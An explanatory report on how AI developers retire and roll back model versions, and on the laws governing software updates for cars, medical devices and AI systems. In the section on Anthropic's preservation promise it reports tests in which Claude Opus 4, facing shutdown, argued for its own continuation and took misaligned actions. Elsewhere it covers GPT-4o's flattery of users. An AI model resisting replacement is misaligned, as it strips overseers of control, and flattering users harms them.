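Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It posts the date on its website and emails customers who use the model through its API, the interface that receives requests from their programs.

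Eleven retired Claude models have a date in their names, which gives a rough idea of how long they were in service. The table lists six of them.

| Model | Date in its name | Retirement | Days between | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 3 | February 29, 2024 | January 5, 2026 | 676 | 189 |
| Haiku 3 | March 7, 2024 | April 20, 2026 | 774 | 60 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | February 19, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 365 | 114 |
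| Opus 4 | May 14, 2025 | June 15, 2026 | 397 | 62 |
| Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 365 | 61 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 427 | 61 |

The median for all eleven is 427 days, or about 14 months. The three from early 2024 lasted between 508 and 774 days, while the five dated 2025 lasted between 365 and 427. Actual service was often slightly shorter, because the date in a model's name is the snapshot date and the release may come later. Notice periods have also become shorter. Anthropic has given 60 to 62 days' notice for all six retirements it has announced since December 2025, which is at or just above the minimum.

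These dates apply only where Anthropic runs the service. Amazon sells Claude models through Bedrock, its platform for AI models, and sets its own schedule. Sonnet 4 left Anthropic's API on June 15, 2026 but stayed on Bedrock until October 14, according to AWS's *Claude Sonnet 4*. Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* set August 23, 2026 as the last day for Haiku 3, also about four months after Anthropic's date. A version with a known fault can therefore stay in use on one platform months after its developer has retired it on another.

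### Errors and automatic replacement

OpenAI also announces retirements in advance, promising at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but it may give as little as two weeks for previews. It can give less notice for safety or legal reasons. On October 14, 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from its API three months later, which is half the promised minimum if OpenAI counts them as generally available.

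Google often replaces a retired model automatically. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and 56 days later, on October 8, it began sending every request for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Google. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reposts Google's announcements, lists a similar change for Gemini 4 Argon on December 15, 63 days after that model's release.

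| Service | Notice | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | At least 60 days | Requests fail |
| OpenAI's API | At least six months for generally available models | Requests fail, though some customers may be able to pay for continued access |
| Google's developer API | Between none and 29 days in its release notes for recent Gemini models | Requests often go to a newer model |
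| Amazon Bedrock, for models launched since September 7, 2026 | Six months for most models, 45 days for others | Requests fail unless the customer has a private arrangement |

An error is disruptive but hard to miss. Automatic replacement keeps a program running, but its owner may not notice that a different model is making the decisions. Suppose an insurer tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on its claims before relying on it. Google stated on September 18 that its 2.5 models were "not deprecated", but it deprecated 2.5 Pro on November 2 and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash on December 1. If the insurer missed the announcement, a model it had not tested would have been assessing its claims that day.

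Replacing a model can also break a program that relies on it. Google warned customers that the newer model did not accept some of the old settings. For Argon, it warned that the replacement might spend longer thinking about complex tasks, which can raise costs and delay answers.

Automatic replacement is useful in an emergency because it moves every program off a dangerous version at once. For a routine retirement, customers should be able to choose in advance whether their programs receive an error or a replacement model, since an unfamiliar model is riskier in a hospital's chatbot than in a shop's.

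Customers may also struggle to find a model's correct retirement date. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a post on Google's forum, a user reported finding no shutdown date for the model on one Google page and October 20, 2026 on another. Google's business platform has a separate schedule, and requests for a retired model there typically return an error, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions*.

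### What retirement does for safety

An old model keeps its weaknesses unless its developer repairs them, and attackers have had longer to find them. Retiring it moves its users to a version with newer protections and leaves the developer with fewer versions to monitor and repair.

But customers can no longer return to a version once it is retired. Google stopped offering Gemini 3.8 Flash's predecessor to developers when the new model had been available for only 36 days. If a serious fault had taken two months to appear, developers could not have switched back on their own. Google could probably have switched them back, because Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed the older model for business customers in mid-November.

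A developer can estimate how long to keep the old version ready. Suppose it wants to catch any fault that affects at least one conversation in 10 million, and its monitoring detects one occurrence in 100. It will then detect the rarest of these faults about once per billion conversations. By the 3/*p* rule for canaries, it needs three billion conversations for a 95% chance of detecting that fault. At 50 million conversations a day, that takes 60 days after the new version starts handling all the traffic.

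### Storage, readiness and access

A developer can store a retired model without being able to run it at short notice, or keep it ready to run but unavailable to customers, at very different costs.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each. The file is two terabytes, so storing three copies costs $150 a month at a monthly rate of $25 per terabyte. Running the model might take 16 AI chips. At $3 an hour each, they cost about $35,000 a month (16 × 3 × 730), even if nobody sends a request. Engineers also have to keep the old model working as chips and serving software change.

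| What the developer keeps | Time to bring the model back | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in storage | Days or weeks | Secure storage | Theft, or a model that no longer runs |
| A version ready to serve | Minutes or hours | Idle chips and maintenance | Software sends users to it by mistake |
| A version open to customers | None | Enough chips for all users, plus support and monitoring | People go on using a model with known faults |

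Theft is the most serious risk of storing a retired model because nobody can reverse it. A thief can retrain the model as freely as someone who downloads a published one. A model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so years later, so it is still worth guarding after newer models replace it. The danger is smaller if anyone can already download an equally capable model.

The developer can keep the stored weights encrypted and offline, and split the key so that no single employee can decrypt them. These precautions make it slower to restore a model in an emergency. A sensible compromise is to keep the most recent predecessor ready to serve and store older models more securely.

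### Anthropic's promise to preserve its models

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives four reasons:

- Some users find a particular model especially useful or appealing, even when newer ones are more capable.
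- Researchers can learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
- Some models have taken harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement.
- Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Anthropic calls this the most speculative reason.

The third reason comes from tests with invented scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 faced shutdown and replacement. The model argued for its continued existence, especially when the new model did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but took what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned" actions when the scenario left it no ethical option. The tests do not measure how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

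A promise to preserve weights can reduce this risk only if the model knows about it, believes it, and treats storage as better than deletion. Anthropic could test this by running the same scenarios with and without an accurate description of the promise. Anthropic also believes that part of the solution is training models to respond better to being replaced.

Users and researchers cannot use stored weights until Anthropic runs them again. The company acknowledges that it still has to retire models, because the cost and complexity of offering them rise roughly in proportion to their number. The best argument for storing the weights is that it preserves the option of running them again at little expense.

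Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use. It said it would record any preferences the model had about future models, but did not promise to act on them. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then published a guidance page for those users.

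Supporters praised the promise as a cheap first step that leaves Anthropic free to do more. Some critics found it absurd to ask software about its retirement. Others wanted Anthropic to publish the old weights so that nobody could lose access, but publishing them would also reveal trade secrets and let anyone remove the safeguards. A more practical objection is that the promise ends if Anthropic closes. Anthropic could arrange for another organisation to guard the weights if that happens.

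### Claude Opus 3

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, the first retirement to follow the full new process. Paying users of its chat service can still choose the model, and developers can request API access, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic chose to keep this model available partly because many users and researchers were fond of it and because it was the company's best-aligned model when it was released in March 2024.

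In its interview, Opus 3 expressed interest in sharing its own reflections. Anthropic suggested a blog and planned to publish weekly essays by the model for at least three months. Staff review the essays but do not edit them, and would veto one only for a strong reason.

The interviews are weak evidence of what a model prefers, if it prefers anything. Anthropic notes that the setting and the model's trust in the company can bias the answers. An outside interviewer might get different answers. The blog costs little, so Anthropic does not need strong evidence to justify it. Running a model for years costs much more, and Anthropic has not promised to do it for other models.

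Anthropic lists Opus 3 as "retired", yet thousands of people could still be using it. Anyone checking whether a faulty version is out of use should therefore ask about each way of reaching it, including chat services, APIs, partner platforms and private contracts.

### GPT-4o leaves, returns and leaves again

OpenAI also brought back a model that users missed, but under pressure. In August 2025, about three months after rolling back an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. A day later, chief executive Sam Altman confirmed that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, according to VentureBeat. Restoring the model was probably easier because OpenAI was still serving it to developers.

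Some of the anger was about GPT-5 itself. The software that chose between its variants was broken for part of launch day, which made the model seem less capable than it was. But Goldman (2025) reports in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that users also mourned models that had served as therapists, friends and romantic partners.

GPT-4o remained available for another six months. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13. The company said that newer models had more of the warmth people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people. The share among paying customers was probably higher, because OpenAI had restored the model only for them.

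Altman had assured users of ample notice, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026). They got 15 days, and many paying users complained. Organisations got 64 days, because they could keep GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A person who confided in the model every evening arguably needed the extra time more than a company did.

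Families have sued OpenAI over GPT-4o. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, filed a case in August 2025, less than three weeks after the model's return. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts. Other families filed similar cases that November. OpenAI denies responsibility.

### Demand as an obstacle

When users protest a model's retirement, the developer cannot tell from the protest alone whether the model was good for them. A person may want GPT-4o back because it wrote better stories, or because it agreed with everything they said. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes one critic's view that the campaign to save GPT-4o was evidence of a problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement.

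That argument goes too far if it treats every objection as a symptom, since people also protest when a company removes a tool they use for work. But if a model's fault is that it pleases people too much, demand for it will be strongest where withdrawal is most needed, and the developer will lose subscriptions by withdrawing it. The developer should therefore judge the harm from evidence other than popularity, such as reviews of conversations and reports from doctors.

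Users' distress still counts as a harm of withdrawing a model. A developer can reduce it by announcing the date early, letting people save their conversations, and telling those who relied on the model for emotional support where else to find it.

GPT-4o's return is weak evidence of how OpenAI would behave in an emergency, because the company did not present either retirement as an urgent safety measure. OpenAI's policy allows faster withdrawals for safety. Anthropic cut off customers immediately when the US government forced it to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

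### Customers who stay on old versions

Many business customers resist new versions because they have already tested the old one, and even a better model may make new mistakes in their particular work.

Suppose an insurer tests both models on 2,000 past claims. The old model gets 1,900 right (95%), and the new one gets 1,920 right (96%). The new model may have corrected 40 of the old one's mistakes but made 20 new ones. Staff should read those 20 before they switch, because one could be a refusal to pay for urgent surgery.

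Testing a new model also takes time. If a maker of medical software needs 90 days to approve one, it has to start before Anthropic's 60 days' notice arrives. A model typically stays in service for 427 days, so the maker would spend about a fifth of that time approving the next one.

Researchers cannot exactly repeat a study that depends on a retired model. A successor's settings may also differ. For example, many people lower a model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses words, to make its answers more consistent. Newer Claude models do not allow changes to this setting, so a researcher who moves from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 loses that control. Developers could help by giving researchers limited access to old models, as Anthropic does with Opus 3.

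These are good reasons for a period of overlap, but not for unlimited access to a version with a serious known fault. The insurer's customers did not choose the old model and may not know that a safer one exists. A developer can reduce the danger during the overlap by putting its newest classifiers in front of the old model and closing it to new customers. Amazon already closes a Bedrock model to new customers once its notice period begins, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using it, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*.

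### What a forced migration should include

When a developer makes customers move, it should give them:

- **A list of what they still use.** Anthropic lets customers download their usage by model and by the key each program uses. This helps a company find a forgotten program that nobody maintains.
- **An account of the differences.** It should cover rejected settings, prices and speed, as well as known changes in behaviour.
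- **Time with both versions.** OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests on both models and compare the answers, delays and costs before switching.
- **Help with customised models.** OpenAI shuts down models that customers have trained further when it retires the model underneath, so those customers may have to repeat the training or find another method.
- **A gradual switch with a way back.** Customers can start with a small share of their traffic, as in any staged rollout. The developer should keep the old version available for a few weeks after most of them have moved.
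- **A warning that reaches the people responsible.** Emails go to former employees and junk folders. A developer can make the old model return errors for ten minutes at an announced time, well before the final date, so that neglected programs fail while there is still time to repair them.

The deadline should depend on why the developer is retiring the model. If the developer only wants to free up chips, it can give a hospital another three months and charge the hospital for them. If attackers are exploiting a fault in the old version, the developer may have to withdraw the model the same day. For such cases, a customer whose service cannot stop needs a tested substitute, preferably from another company.

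## What the law requires before and after an update

Keeping an old version ready is of little use if the maker may not legally reinstall it. The rules on updates differ between countries and between products, but four questions make them easier to compare:

- Does the maker need approval before it sends an update?
- What must it record?
- What must happen if an update fails, and may the maker go back to an older version?
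- What must the maker do after it finds a defect?

### US vehicle recalls

Carmakers in the United States don't need approval before they sell a car or update its software. They certify that each vehicle meets federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards. A carmaker may not knowingly disable equipment that a standard requires, so an update that switched off the rear-view camera would be illegal even if the company had tested it thoroughly.

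Vehicle makers have to keep complaints and other records of possible safety defects for ten years. Federal recall rules do not require a log of every software version, but a company without one will struggle to write a recall report. In the report, the company has to identify the affected vehicles, estimate what share of them have the defect, and list the events that led to its decision.

Once a vehicle maker decides that a safety defect exists, it must report the defect to NHTSA within five working days. It normally has to write to owners within 60 days of that report, and it then sends the agency quarterly figures on how many vehicles it has repaired.

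A repair sent over the air still counts as a recall because the defect triggers the duty to report, whatever the method of repair. Waymo's recall of February 2024 is an extreme case. Two of its cars had hit the same pickup truck, minutes apart, while a tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle. Waymo told NHTSA about the collisions four days later, on December 15, 2023. According to Shepardson's *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (2024), all 444 vehicles were in Waymo's possession and had the new software by the time it filed the recall. In its reply, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), NHTSA still treated the filing as a safety recall under federal law.

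The filing put the defect on the public record even though every car had already been repaired. It also gave NHTSA a stated remedy to check, as the agency later did with the school bus recall. Waymo called the 2024 recall voluntary because NHTSA had not ordered it, but the law still requires a maker to disclose a safety defect it has identified.

The rules are weaker on timing. The five days start only when the company makes its decision, although NHTSA can seek a penalty if the company should have decided sooner. Waymo filed about a month after the last car received the 2024 correction. Filing after the repair gets repairs onto the road quickly, but it also means nobody outside the company has to review a repair before the whole fleet runs it.

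US vehicle law has no special procedure for rollbacks. In 2021, Tesla returned some of its testers' cars to older software within hours, and it needed no permission to do so.

### UN Regulation 156

Many other countries, including Japan, the UK and those in the EU, approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156*, in force since January 22, 2021, extends this system to software. The approval authority first audits the manufacturer's software update management system, its procedures for testing, recording and sending updates. The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority then checks that the vehicle can receive updates safely.

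After that, the manufacturer can send most updates without asking for permission. For each one, it has to assess whether the change affects an existing approval or requires an extension, as the software company itemis explains. A new music app would do neither, but a change to how strongly the car steers itself back into its lane would probably require an extension, which the manufacturer would need before releasing the update. The same duty applies to updates that a mechanic installs by cable.

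According to slides by Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, the manufacturer must record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, its effect on any approval, the conditions for installing it and confirmation that the manufacturer tested it. Approved systems can also have a software identification number, which inspectors can read from the vehicle. For instance, the number for steering begins "R79" because UN Regulation 79 covers steering. The manufacturer must be able to list the software versions each number covers.

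These numbers are less precise than the hashes in a version record. A manufacturer has to change the number only when new software leads to a new or extended approval, so two cars with the same number may run slightly different code. An investigator asking why one of them braked late still needs the manufacturer's own records. A working paper on a revision of the Regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, discusses how the numbers should apply to cars already on the road.

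If an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. It may start an update only if it has enough power to finish and, if necessary, to recover. It must also tell the user whether the update succeeded.

This duty is narrow because "failed" refers to the installation. Suppose a car installs new braking software correctly, and a month later the maker discovers that the software brakes too late in the rain. The update has not failed in the Regulation's sense, so the duty to restore does not apply. A maker could meet the requirement with a car that recovers from every interrupted download but whose downgrade protection blocks a return to the previous version once an installation is complete.

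The Regulation does not cover defects, which fall under other laws. In the EU, the general law on vehicle approval requires a manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall a vehicle that breaks the rules or presents a serious risk, and to inform the approval authority immediately.

### China's notice and national standard

China's industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice on February 25, 2025, covering cars with driver assistance and over-the-air updates, according to CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*. The notice took effect when it was published three days later.

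Chinese rules involve the government earlier than American rules do. A manufacturer must file an update with the industry ministry before releasing it, and needs approval for any change to a technical characteristic that the ministry approved. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *China mandates regulatory approval for EV over-the-air updates* reports that updates related to autonomous driving also need approval. Manufacturers must test and report on safety features and submit details of their updates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's notice on approval, recall*. In April 2025 the ministry explained the filing requirements to nearly 60 representatives of carmakers and its own equipment centre, SMM reported.

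China's compulsory national standard GB 44496-2024 sets technical requirements for vehicle software updates. It has applied to newly approved vehicle types since January 1, 2026, and will apply to types with older approvals from 2028. Like Regulation 156, it provides for an update management system, software identification numbers and a duty to return to a usable earlier version or a safe state after a failed over-the-air update.

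One aim of the notice is to stop makers from using updates to hide defects. Suppose a car sometimes accelerates by itself, and the maker removes the fault in an update described as "improved driving comfort". Later drivers are safer, but someone who crashed the week before may never learn that the fault caused the crash, and the regulator cannot check the repair or ask whether other models share the fault.

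In China, an update that repairs a defect is a recall, and the maker must also suspend production and sales of the affected vehicles until it fixes the problem, according to the consultancy APA Engineering. The suspension keeps more faulty cars from reaching buyers. It also makes admitting a defect expensive, which gives a maker another reason to disguise the repair. Advance filing discourages this, because officials can compare what a maker said about an update with later complaints and crash reports.

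China's market regulator proposed more detailed rules in August 2025. The draft would forbid companies from releasing updates without filing them, sending customers versions without thoroughly testing them, or concealing defects, according to Yicai's *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control*. Digital Policy Alert records that the consultation closed on September 15.

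### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical AI before sale. A maker generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For a model that improves with new data, this could mean an application for every retraining.

A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get specific future changes approved together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts: a description of the changes, the maker's methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks, including how the changes affect one another. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from an authorised plan may be breaking the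 law, and the FDA can seize products or ask a court to stop their sale.

Suppose a company sells software that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. It detects 92% of diseased eyes but wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. The company's plan might contain the following.

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain the model on new photographs from the same types of camera and the same kinds of patient, to reduce false alarms |
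| Test | Run the original and the retrained version on 1,000 diseased and 3,000 healthy eyes, from clinics that supplied no training data. Three specialists decide the correct answers |
| Threshold | False alarms fall significantly, and a 95% confidence interval rules out a loss of more than 2 percentage points in the share of diseased eyes detected |
| Action on failure | Record the failure, do not release the new version, and keep the current one |
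| After release | Specialists recheck a sample every month. If detection falls below 88%, all clinics return to the previous version |

In the test, the original version detects 920 of the 1,000 diseased eyes and the retrained version detects 915, a loss of 0.5 percentage points. The retrained version finds 25 that the original missed and misses 30 that the original found. Because both versions examined the same eyes, the standard error of the loss depends on the 55 eyes on which they disagree, and is about √55 / 1,000, or 0.74 points. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.95 points to a gain of 0.95, so even the largest loss in the interval is just inside the limit. False alarms fall from 300 to 210, far more than chance would explain. The company can release the new version without another application.

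Suppose instead that the retrained version still detects 915 diseased eyes, but finds 35 that the original missed and misses 40 that the original found. The standard error rises to 0.87 points, and the interval extends to a loss of 2.2 points. The company must keep the current version, even though the totals are the same as before. It may repeat the test only if it can trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan, such as a damaged file.

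Unlimited attempts would make the threshold much weaker. A version that is exactly 2 points worse has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the company tried 20 such versions and the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40). The FDA asks makers how they will prevent this kind of bias when they use the same test data repeatedly.

The agency also wants the company to compare each new version with both the original device and the version before it, because small losses could otherwise add up. If the company compared each version only with the one before, five updates that each lost 2 points would take detection from 92% to 82% without breaking the rule.

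An improvement can still fall outside the plan. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software that detects when a patient is becoming unstable can predict it in advance after retraining. The maker would have to apply again before advertising the new ability, because the plan contained no test of predictions. In another example, the maker of ventilator software makes a permitted change but has to use a different standard for judging correct answers, which also requires a new application.

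Makers must document each change in their quality records. The FDA recommends telling users that a device has a plan, what has changed and how well the current version performs. It also asks whether the maker will have criteria or a plan for returning devices to an earlier version. Under separate rules for defects, a maker that corrects a device to reduce a risk to health generally has ten working days to report the correction.

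Such plans suit devices with one purpose and a clear measure of success. A general chatbot would be much harder to cover because nobody can list all its uses, let alone set a threshold for each.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk systems most heavily. These include systems that rank job applicants or assess credit, and safety components of certain products. Before selling one, the provider, usually its developer, must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight. For many systems, the provider can carry out the assessment itself.

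After an update, the provider needs a new assessment only if the update is a "substantial modification". The current text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Correcting a spelling mistake in a hiring system's menus would not qualify. Retraining the system on another country's applicants might qualify if its accuracy changed, and using it to choose whom to dismiss would qualify.

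For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are explicitly excluded from substantial modifications. This resembles the FDA's plan, but with less outside control. The FDA reviews every plan, whereas a provider that assesses its own hiring system also judges whether it has described the future changes precisely enough.

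A customer can become responsible for a system by changing it. If a bank substantially modifies a credit model it has bought, the bank takes on the provider's duties for the modified version. The original provider must supply information and technical access, unless it had clearly said that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years. Customers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which may be too short. If a hiring system rejects qualified people for eight months before anyone notices, the logs of its earliest decisions may already be gone.

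The Act has no separate rollback procedure, but it accepts backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. A provider that finds its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, as appropriate. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall covers systems that customers already have. Customers who have reason to think that a system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities, without waiting for the provider to agree.

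Companies do not have to follow these rules yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 delayed the duties by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, for high-risk uses such as hiring, and by 12 months, to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities as reasons.

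Even then, the rules on modification will not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves mainly to their own safety laws. The amendment moved machinery into the same group, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A developer needs no approval to release or update one, but it must notify the European Commission within two weeks if the model reaches the level of capability that the Act associates with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has reached this level if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

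The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model. It can then ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2, 2026, and the July amendment expanded the enforcement powers of its AI Office, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

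Such a recall would do little about weights that people have already downloaded.

### Liability for updates

Liability for injuries caused by an update is a separate question from approval. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect, even if the injured person cannot prove negligence. The harm can be death, injury, damage to property, lost personal data or a medically recognised psychological condition.

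Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. The Directive removes this defence for defects caused by software or updates within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can still send updates, or have someone else send them, keeps that control after the sale.

Suppose a robot lawnmower is safe when its owner buys it in 2027, but an update in 2028 makes it fail to detect bare feet. The manufacturer is liable for the injuries because it sent the update. It may also be liable if it sends no update and the mower becomes unsafe, for example because attackers discover how to take control of it. If the manufacturer offers a repair and the owner never installs it, the failure to install it is generally outside the manufacturer's control.

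The same reasoning applies to rollbacks. If the manufacturer returns the mower to a version that sometimes fails to stop when the stop button is pressed, it cannot defend itself by pointing out that the version was once the best available. The manufacturer should warn owners, restrict the mower if possible and repair the old fault quickly.

Good records also become more valuable, because a court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company does not comply. Courts can take a recall into account, but a recall alone does not create a presumption of a defect, according to the Directive's introduction.

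### Does an emergency rollback need approval?

Suppose version 8 of an AI system has started to fail dangerously, and its maker wants to reinstall version 7 tonight. Under most of these rules, the maker does not need new approval if version 7 was already approved and nothing else has changed, though the exceptions depend on the product.

In the United States, a carmaker can roll its software back from version 8 to version 7 immediately, provided version 7 meets all current safety standards. If version 8 has a safety defect, the carmaker must report it even if every car is back on version 7 by the next morning.

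Under Regulation 156, a carmaker has to treat a rollback from version 8 to version 7 as another update. It must check that version 7 is compatible with each car, record its assessment and make sure the identification numbers match the software again. The maker doesn't need a new approval if version 7 is still within the vehicle's existing one. But if it released version 8 to meet a new legal requirement, going back could make the car non-compliant.

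The law is most likely to delay a rollback when the product is a car in China. A rollback sent over the air is an update, so the filing duty appears to cover it, and the maker may need approval if the versions differ in their automated driving. Because the rollback repairs a defect, it is also a recall. The maker can meanwhile warn drivers not to use the affected function. It would help if regulators accepted a rollback package in advance, together with the filing for version 8.

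In the United States, the maker of a medical device can roll back an update if the device's authorised plan includes the rollback. Without such a plan, FDA guidance on software changes generally lets the maker return the device to the specification that the agency most recently cleared. If the earlier version was never cleared and was released outside any plan, the maker would have to show that going back to it does not need its own application.

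Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, returning to version 7 should not count as a substantial modification if that version passed its assessment and still complies. The provider can remove any doubt by describing the rollback in the first assessment. Version 7's certificate, if it needed one, must still be valid. Certificates last at most five years for AI in products and four for high-risk uses such as hiring. If version 7 also breaks the rules, the provider can disable the system without an assessment. For some systems, a national authority can allow temporary use before an assessment is complete, for example to protect life, but only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements.

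**A general-purpose model.** The developer can go back without asking anyone in the EU, unless the Commission has restricted the older version.

Aviation regulators can require a rollback, as EASA did with the A320. In every case, the maker will act faster if it has already prepared the legal documents for version 7 along with the software.

### The rules compared

The table leaves out the Product Liability Directive, which requires no approval but makes manufacturers pay for harm. The entries for high-risk AI describe the duties that start in December 2027 and August 2028.

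| Rules | Approval before an update | Records | Rollback or failed update | After a defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle law | None | Complaints and other defect records for ten years | No special rules | Report within five working days, notify owners, repair free of charge |
| UN Regulation 156 | Only if the update affects an existing approval | Purpose, affected systems, tests and software versions | After a failed over-the-air installation, restore the old version or enter a safe state | Other laws apply |
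| China's notice and standard | Filing for all updates; approval for some | Test results and update details | Similar to Regulation 156; a later rollback probably needs filing | Recall, with production and sales suspended |
| FDA change control plan | None for changes in the plan; usually a new application for other significant changes | Each change and its test results, including failures | The maker can include rollback criteria in the plan | Report corrections that reduce a health risk, generally within ten working days |
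| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | New assessment after a substantial modification | Technical documentation for ten years; customers' logs for at least six months | No separate procedure | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall immediately |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | None | Technical documentation, available to the Commission on request | No separate procedure | The Commission can seek a restriction, withdrawal or recall |

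## Who should be able to send, stop, reverse and reinstate an update

Most laws on updates let a company decide when to change its fleet and let an authority object afterwards. Few specify who else may stop the fleet or who decides when it can restart. Sending, stopping, reversing and reinstating an update are separate powers, and a mistake with each does a different kind of damage.

| Power | What the holder can do | What a wrong decision can cause |
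|---|---|---|
| Send | Put a new version on the fleet | A new fault in every copy |
| Stop | Halt a version or the whole service | Loss of a useful service, or cars standing in traffic |
| Reverse | Return the fleet to an earlier version | The return of old faults |
| Reinstate | Put a stopped version back into use | Harm from a danger that someone had already found |

### Five possible holders

The developer knows the system best. Its engineers can look for the cause of a fault, and they have the old versions and the signing keys, so they can act within minutes. But a developer loses money and reputation when it stops its product, while other people bear much of the harm if it keeps running. Product liability makes the developer pay for some of that harm, but only afterwards. A developer with permanent access to its customers' machines could also disable those machines, perhaps because its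 government told it to.

The operator runs the fleet from day to day. A bus company knows when a route is icy, and a hospital knows which wards depend on a chatbot. Either can quickly take the system out of use. But few operators can judge an update, because they have neither the code nor the staff to examine it. They also earn money by keeping the service going. A company such as Waymo is both developer and operator, so neither role provides an independent check on the other.

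Owners and customers have a strong claim to a say because they paid for the product, may be using it when it fails, and can lose a function they bought it for when it is updated. But most of them cannot tell a good update from a bad one, and a car owner who refuses a brake repair endangers pedestrians who did not choose that risk. Owners should be able to choose when to install an update and to decline new features, but not to postpone a serious safety repair indefinitely and keep driving.

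A regulator can force a company to stop, and it can protect people who are neither customers nor shareholders. Courts and elected politicians can hold the regulator to account. It usually knows less than the developer and takes longer to act, although EASA ordered the A320 rollback on the same day that Airbus warned of the problem. Officials may grow too close to an industry, or use their powers against a company they dislike. They also tend to be blamed more for an accident they allowed than for a useful service they kept switched off, so they may be slow to reinstate a service.

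Independent assessors can have technical skill and no stake in sales, so they are well suited to checking a repair before a service resumes. But an assessor whom the developer hires may want to be hired again. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill from July, could limit this problem by forbidding large AI developers to make an auditor's fee depend on the result. It would also require separate verification organisations to send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, making it harder for the developer to soften an unwelcome report first. Assessors would still bear little of the harm from their mistakes, so they need legal duties of their own.

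### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released a model version, another party stopped it, and the two negotiated its return. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

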